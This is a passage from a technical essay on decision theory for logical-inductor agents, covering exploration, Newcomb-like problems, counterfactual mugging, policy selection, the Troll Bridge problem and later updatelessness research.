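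The same exploration rule can make an agent refuse XOR blackmail, but for the bad reason that it is too confident it will pay. Suppose disasters happen once in a million rounds. An agent that would refuse gets a letter only after a disaster, so nearly every letter would go to an agent about to pay. If the agent paid in 1% of all rounds, receiving a letter would make it about 99.99% sure that it was going to pay, and the exploration rule would then make it refuse. To keep its confidence at 99%, it can pay in only about one round in 10,000. In almost every other round, the blackmailer finds that the agent would refuse and sends nothing, so the agent does well. Demski thought that other ways of exploring did only a little better.

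### Is two-boxing a mistake?

When the predictor can't foresee explorations, the agent's evidence correctly shows that taking the 10 yields 0.005 more in any given round. Demski nevertheless regards two-boxing as a failure. An agent would do best by two-boxing when the predictor expected it to one-box, but no agent can reliably fool a logical inductor this way. The realistic choice is between predictably one-boxing and predictably two-boxing, and predictably one-boxing earns far more.

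Kosoy disputed this in the discussion of Finnveden's post, arguing that decision theorists go wrong by assuming a model of the world without asking how an agent could have learned it. When Newcomb's problem repeats, Kosoy argued, any reinforcement learner will come to one-box because one-boxing gets it the money. The theorem of Bell and colleagues, which seems to contradict this, is about a predictor that forecasts the agent's probabilities and can't foresee how the agent's random choice will turn out. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem.

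Kosoy distinguished two cases for predictors weaker than the agent. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, a patient agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled. If the predictor only analyses the agent's program and ignores its choices, the agent will two-box, but Kosoy doubted that this was a fair test. Kosoy's half-serious example was a "predictor" whose program always defects and contains a comment saying that it does so only because it knows the other player will defect; an agent can't be blamed for failing to influence such a program.

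Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak to matter, but asked about an agent that cares mainly about the present round. Kosoy replied that such an agent should two-box, since it prefers an immediate gain to a full box later. Demski answered that the predictor might study the agent's program and get even the first forecast right. A predictable one-boxer would then earn more in the first round too, so impatience couldn't justify two-boxing. Kosoy objected that an agent with much more computing power could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but had no reason to, and that it might do better to decide early in its deliberation, while the predictor could still follow its reasoning.

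This seems right as a criticism of LIDT's design, since an agent built to always take the 5 would get 0.105 per round instead of 0.011. But it doesn't show how an agent could learn this from exploration. Oesterheld's theory of bounded inductive rationality, which Demski co-authored, helps only partly. Its agents test hypotheses that recommend an action and predict a reward, and follow those whose actions earn the predicted reward. They learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem because they come to earn, on average, at least as much as any option can be efficiently shown to guarantee. But in Garrabrant's version, taking the 5 guarantees only 0.005, because the market may not predict it. Taking the 10 guarantees 0.010, so this result gives no reason to expect one-boxing there.

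### Counterfactual mugging

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor foresees everything the agent does. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for a small sum. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a large sum, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that sees tails gains nothing by paying, but before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays.

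Garrabrant's version replaces the coin with a random bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit when it acts. The predictor has its own logical inductor, Q_n, which is much more powerful than the agent's but learns the bits much later. It also knows exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of the bit. The utility is

U_n = (A_n + b_n·100·Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

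When the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. Leaving exploration aside, the agent has four possible policies:

| Action if b_n = 0 | Action if b_n = 1 | Utility if b_n = 0 | Utility if b_n = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
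| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The LIDT agent ends up with the last policy. If the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its utility, so it takes the 10. If the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0, so it takes the 10 again. It averages 0.010, although it could have averaged 0.0575 by taking the 5 whenever the bit was 0.

The agent would do better if it didn't know the bit. It would then have to take the same action in both cases, and the predictor would foresee that action even when the agent was exploring. Taking the 5 would have an expected utility of (5 + 50)/1000, or 0.055, against 0.010 for the 10, so the agent would learn to take the 5. (Garrabrant's post says that this agent would converge to the 10. This seems to be a slip, since the same sentence says that the predictor rewards exploring into the 5 and punishes exploring into the 10.)

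Garrabrant gives everyday examples of the same structure. People who have no secret may still refuse to answer certain questions, even though refusing hurts them somewhat socially, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players likewise have to consider how they would have played other hands. The problem also gives an agent a reason to replace its decision theory. An agent that doesn't yet know the bit, but knows it will take the 10 either way, would prefer to commit to taking the 5 if the bit is 0.

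Kosoy was not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging. An agent can't easily learn from observation that its reward depends on what it would have done in a situation that didn't occur. Kosoy suggested letting the agent make binding commitments in advance, so it could observe how the predictor responds to them. Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it had learned enough, and Kosoy replied that the commitments should expire.

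### Why an inductor cannot go back to its prior

Updateless choice solves the problem for an ordinary Bayesian agent. The agent compares the average utilities of the four policies under its prior, which gives each value of the bit probability one half. It chooses to take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1, and follows this policy after learning the bit.

A logical inductor has no comparable prior. A Bayesian agent's beliefs are its prior conditioned on its evidence, so it can work out what it would believe without a given piece of evidence. An inductor's prices come from a history of trading. When the deductive process settles a sentence, some traders gain money and others lose it, which affects later prices for many other sentences. The inductor keeps no record of what those prices would have been if the sentence had not been settled.

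Researchers tried to use universal inductors to supply a prior. These inductors spread their probability over all consistent assignments of truth values instead of starting from one set of axioms. In the proposed agent, one part worked out logical facts. A second part used the universal inductor's fixed probabilities to choose a policy, which specified an action for each set of facts the first part might output.

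The design fails when the bit in counterfactual mugging is a distant digit of π. To choose the right policy, the agent has to consider it possible that the digit has a different value. A universal inductor gives more weight to sequences with short descriptions. A short program can produce all the digits of π, while a sequence that follows π for a long way and then departs from it needs a longer description. A powerful universal inductor therefore assigns a high probability to the correct digit, even without being given the axioms of arithmetic. The design fails because the agent needs uncertainty about the results of computations, and the inductor's uncertainty is about which theory is true.

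The nearest thing to a prior in an ordinary logical inductor is one of its earlier states, which policy selection uses to choose a rule for acting on later beliefs. The probabilities in an early enough state don't reflect the digit's value, but they also reflect less information about everything else, including how the predictor behaves.

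## Policy selection, the Troll Bridge problem and what followed

LIDT agents two-box because they explore unpredictably, so they only learn the results of actions that nobody expected. In late 2017, Demski looked for a way to explore that a predictor could foresee but the agent's own inductor could not. *Predictable Exploration* proposed using an earlier stage of the inductor to decide when to explore. For example, the agent might explore whenever the inductor's day-20 state gives one action too high a probability. That state can't predict these explorations, so its estimates for every action are based on real trials. But a predictor with enough time to run 1,000 days of trading can repeat the 20-day calculation and foresee each exploration.

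An agent that used only the inductor's day-20 state would be predictable, but it would ignore everything the inductor learned afterward. Demski therefore split the decision between an early state of the inductor and a later one.

### Choosing a policy early

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives this procedure for problem n:

1. Run the inductor to day f(n), which is much earlier than day n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, this is about day 20 for the millionth problem.
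2. Go through a list of policies, which are programs that take the prices P_n and output an action. For each one, work out the expected utility given that the agent selects it.
3. Select the policy with the highest expected utility or, in an exploration round, a random policy.
4. Run the inductor to day n, give its prices to the selected policy, and take the action that comes out.

One possible policy is to apply the plain agent's rule to P_n, so an agent choosing a policy at the early state can leave the decision to the later state whenever more computation would help.

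On day f(n), sentences that mention the number n may still be too long for the market to trade. The agent therefore estimates how well a policy does in an unspecified problem x for which f(x) equals f(n), and the policy can look up the real n later. The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must grow slowly, because with too many unfamiliar policies, the highest estimate would usually belong to one that the market overrated. Traders can correct this by betting against all the policies near the top, as long as the list is short enough for them to search.

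The agent explores policies rather than actions because of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that predictably cooperates gives the other player a reason to defect. NicerBot is a more useful policy to try. It cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the other player's cooperation. In the earlier example, the other player's cooperation was worth 0.6 and defecting added 0.2. Against NicerBot, a player loses 0.002 and gains 0.006 for each extra percentage point of predictable cooperation, so it does better by cooperating. Two NicerBots raise each other's probabilities until both cooperate.

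This isn't quite an equilibrium. If NicerBot adds one percentage point, it cooperates fully with a player who cooperates 99% of the time, so that player has no reason to cooperate more. *Predictable Exploration* also notes that LIEDT and LICDT would defect against NicerBot, and that a shrewd opponent might defect on purpose to teach the agent a more generous policy.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

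Policy selection does best in problems where knowing more hurts the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the agent can run its inductor to day 1,000,000 and the predictor can run one only to day 1,000. The predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box if it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%.

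By day 1,000,000, an LIDT agent has worked out what the predictor did. It treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation, but it learns from earlier problems that the agent two-boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

An agent using policy selection chooses its policy on day 20, before its inductor can tell what the predictor will do. By then it has learned that the predictor can repeat a 20-day calculation, so it expects a full box if it selects a one-boxing policy and an empty box otherwise. It therefore selects the one-boxing policy, even though it will know the contents of the box by the time it acts.

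With the 95% threshold, the agent can do slightly better than always one-boxing by one-boxing with probability 96%. The box is still full, and the agent gets the extra $1,000 in 4% of rounds, for an average of $1,000,040. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point of two-boxing costs the agent $10,000 and gains it $10, so the agent always one-boxes.

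Demski doubted that a proof-based agent could use the same method. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it finds a proof, in a stronger theory than the agent's, that the agent one-boxes. An agent that always stopped thinking early would one-box, but it would also stop early in problems where thinking longer helps. To know when to stop, it would have to reach a point where it had already checked that the predictor's proofs were reliable and the predictor could still prove its choice. Demski thought such a point very unlikely to exist, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. An inductor doesn't need to check the stronger theory because it can learn from experience to trust the theory's results.

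### How early is early enough?

The same method handles several of the earlier problems. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent learns to take the 10 because it tries every policy. In counterfactual mugging, it agrees to pay as long as the coin is too hard to compute by day f(n). It also refuses XOR blackmail. In Demski's version, the blackmailer simulates how the agent would respond to a letter, whether or not it sends one. In the early state's estimates, disasters are equally likely under every policy, so a policy of paying only loses money.

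Demski adds a problem in which a creator runs an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It selects a flower-planting policy if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. This approach fails if the designer gives the inductor axioms about the agent from the start.

In May 2017, Demski had proposed another approach, average decision theory, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. The agent compares a finite set of strategies by their average utility over all the problems so far and switches when another strategy is ahead by more than a fixed margin. If the coins in counterfactual mugging are successive digits of π, paying has the higher average, so the agent pays. Under certain conditions, its long-run average comes within the margin of the best strategy's. But the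 method assumes that the agent already has correct counterfactuals, and the agent's choice depends on which problems are in the sequence. If the sequence includes only the digits for which the predictor asks for money, the agent refuses to pay.

Policy selection needs a good choice of f, though it doesn't need such a sequence to define an average. If f grows slowly, the agent can stay ignorant of easier coins and keep up with weaker predictors, but it also chooses its policies using cruder beliefs. For example, if the inductor needs 100 days to form sensible beliefs about policies and f(n) = log₂ n, the agent would choose sensibly only from about problem 10^30 onwards.

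Demski accepted the trade-off but objected that the theory gives no guidance on how to make it. In the discussion of the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the start and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise them. Years later, Richard Ngo suggested letting a still earlier state decide how to use the state on day f(n). Martín Soto, who had worked on the question with Demski, answered that extra stages give more protection against knowing too much, but also give more power to a very early state with silly beliefs.

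Soto thought the problem had no general solution, because an agent can't know which information to ignore without first thinking about it. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) draws on the joint work to argue that fully satisfactory updatelessness probably doesn't exist. This seems to fit policy selection, where every success depends on someone choosing an f that suits the problem.

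### The troll and the bridge

Policy selection fails on the Troll Bridge problem for every growing f. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring. Staying is worth 5, crossing safely 10, and crossing in an exploration round 0.

Suppose the inductor initially estimates the utility of crossing at 2. The agent crosses only when it explores, and each time the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, so the estimate falls towards 0. Exploration therefore makes the trader behind the false belief richer, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it bankrupted that trader.

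An agent that starts out expecting 8 seems to be safe. It crosses deliberately and gets 10, and although an occasional exploration pays 0, its estimate for crossing stays well above 5. But Demski, crediting the main ideas to Eisenstat, sketched a proof that this agent eventually stops crossing too. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses in problem n, its utility is 0", for some sufficiently large n. The argument runs as follows:

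1. Suppose the deductive process has proved C by day f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses in problem n.
3. The agent must have crossed either because the policy it judged best told it to or because it was exploring.
4. By day f(n), the inductor has taken account of the proof. It expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so the policy it judges best is to stay.
5. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is 0.
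6. So if the deductive process has proved C by day f(n), C is true.
7. This argument uses only the agent's program and the rules of the problem, so the deductive process can prove the statement in step 6.
8. By Löb's theorem, the deductive process therefore proves C itself.

Once the inductor has this proof, the agent crosses only when it explores. A long record of safe crossings doesn't change this, because C concerns only problems beyond a certain point. The agent's behavior makes C true in every round from then on, much as the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem made its own conclusion true.

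A slower-growing f only postpones this. The proof covers all sufficiently large n at once, so the deductive process finds it after some fixed number of days. If that takes 1,000 days and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent can keep crossing until about problem 2^1000, when f(n) reaches 1,000. An f that stopped growing could avoid the proof, but the agent would then choose all its later policies from the same immature beliefs.

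### Does the proof work?

Demski hadn't checked the sketch in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano didn't believe it. Christiano was wary of the phrase "sufficiently large" and of the use of Löb's theorem. He suggested considering an inductor in which one trader starts with 90% of the wealth and trades to make the agent cross. If the trader could keep the expected utility of crossing high after the proof appeared, step 4 would fail.

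Demski replied that this depends on how the inductor treats proofs. If it assigns a sentence probability 1 as soon as the deductive process proves it, the trader loses its money at once and step 4 holds. If the inductor comes to believe sentences soon after they are proved, but not immediately, the trader might delay it long enough to block the argument. Demski said he would be surprised if the trader could do this, but agreed that someone should check.

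Demski's later write-up, *Troll Bridge*, gives fuller proofs for simpler agents. It reports that LIDT with exploration may cross successfully for a long time before finding the proof and stopping, but it leaves out the derivation. The argument against inductor-based agents is therefore convincing for inductors that accept proofs immediately, but less certain for others.

### Is it a mistake to refuse?

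Simpler versions of the problem help show what, if anything, is wrong with refusing to cross. In one, the agent acts only on proofs. Crossing is worth −10 if arithmetic is inconsistent and 10 otherwise, and staying is worth 0. The agent uses Löb's theorem in a similar way to prove that crossing leads to −10. The trouble is that it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski doesn't blame it for staying, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

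A commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane when put this way: if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do, so the bridge would blow up. Demski accepted the paraphrase but not the conclusion. Demski argued that a chess player judging a move should work out what it leads to without assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise, the player might avoid the move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it. The commenter asked for a real chess position where this happens. Demski replied that such cases need not be common, and that Troll Bridge might be too hard but was still a useful test of theories of counterfactuals.

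The commenter's defence is weaker for an agent that works with probabilities. Here the agent crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of exactly zero, a form of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. If an explosion has a utility of −0.000001 and a safe crossing has a utility of 10, crossing is worthwhile even if an explosion is 99.9999% likely. But the Löbian argument makes the agent certain of an explosion, so it doesn't cross. The troll exploits the chicken rule, which the agent needs to avoid spurious proofs in problems like five-and-ten.

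### What passing the test would mean

Demski never presented policy selection as a final answer. In the 2017 post, he called it "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though one that solved more problems than any other trick he knew. Besides the lack of guidance on f, he objected that the agent is locked into its policy. He wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without regretting its earlier choices.

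By 2021, he was looking for a different kind of solution. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* sets two conditions for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could cross safely if it chose to. A learner that doesn't reason logically can fail to cross a bridge whose troll punishes exploration, but only if it starts out pessimistic, so this case doesn't meet the first condition. If the troll also punishes anyone who crosses without a record of safe crossings, every learner fails, but none could have succeeded, so this case doesn't meet the second condition.

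A solution must also let the agent cross while assigning probability 1 to proved sentences. Assigning them a lower probability might block the proof, but it would also expose the agent to bets it was certain to lose, and there seems to be no reason to do so apart from Troll Bridge.

Demski proposed that an agent keep two separate estimates for each action, a conditional expectation and a counterfactual one. They should come to agree in real situations, because he had found a way to extract money from agents whose estimates differ. But the agent wouldn't calculate one from the other. Suppose both estimates for crossing are 10. If the agent then imagines having a proof of C, the conditional expectation falls to 0, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent would still cross deliberately in that imagined case, so step 4 of the argument fails and there is no proof of C. Both estimates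 therefore stay at 10. Demski showed this only for hand-picked estimates and had no general rule for learning them.

### Hypotheses that have to pay for their promises

In 2023, Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed an alternative, a theory of bounded inductive rationality in which the agent makes no estimates for untaken actions. The agent estimates its own reward and tests hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

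In the five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis recommends taking the 10 and promises a utility of 1. Every test of it yields exactly 1, so the shortfall is always zero and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be at least 1. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it must earn 1 on average, which requires taking the 10 in nearly every round. A wealthy trader could hold an inductor's estimate down without losing money, but here a low estimate only makes the agent test the hypothesis.

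Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, so it soon lacks the wealth to bid high. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round falls toward zero, so the agent loses less and less reward to bad hypotheses on average.

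The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. It also learns to value unpredictable options at their average reward. If the reward for one option is a remote binary digit of π and the reward for another is a known amount, the agent learns to choose the first when the known amount is below 0.5 and the second when it is above 0.5.

The theory also allows two such agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the present round. More generally, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. This shows that some such agents can cooperate, but not that every pair will.

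Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor instead, but concluded that this fails for the reason Garrabrant gave. Random exploration could fix it, but they didn't think a theory of rationality should require agents to randomise. They conjectured that one could use inductors with pseudorandom exploration to build agents that meet their own criterion.

### After MIRI

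MIRI ended its support for this line of research in 2024. MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had come to doubt that its work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI had considered redirecting the team or hosting it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for just over a month but was returning to research.

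In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that can rewrite itself would choose not to. They show that an updateless agent that selects its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its utility depends only on its behaviour. The proof is simple because such an agent never has to trust a later decision. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they need stronger assumptions, including roughly that the agent knows how good its next choice will be before it knows what it will choose.

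These results use ordinary probability. To extend them to agents with limited computing power, Demski and colleagues return to logical inductors and the problem of early beliefs. They want an agent to use what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to, and they illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging. The predictor asks for $10 after heads, and the reward after tails is $100. The coin is biased, and the agent doesn't know the bias but sees some practice tosses first.

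If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Policy selection can't make this distinction by itself, because f(n) sets a single cutoff for every kind of information.

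An updateless agent also needs a definition of an observation. For an inductor, the natural candidate is its full list of prices, but a sentence stating all of tomorrow's prices is too long to trade on today's market. Eisenstat proposed assigning probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on learning the new prices. This would give the inductor something like the prior it lacked in counterfactual mugging. But the proposal still allows an inductor to be certain that its prices will never change, in which case any change would be an update on an event of probability zero. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions, such as requiring an agent that believes a general statement to believe its instances, even those too long to trade. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would support an updateless agent.
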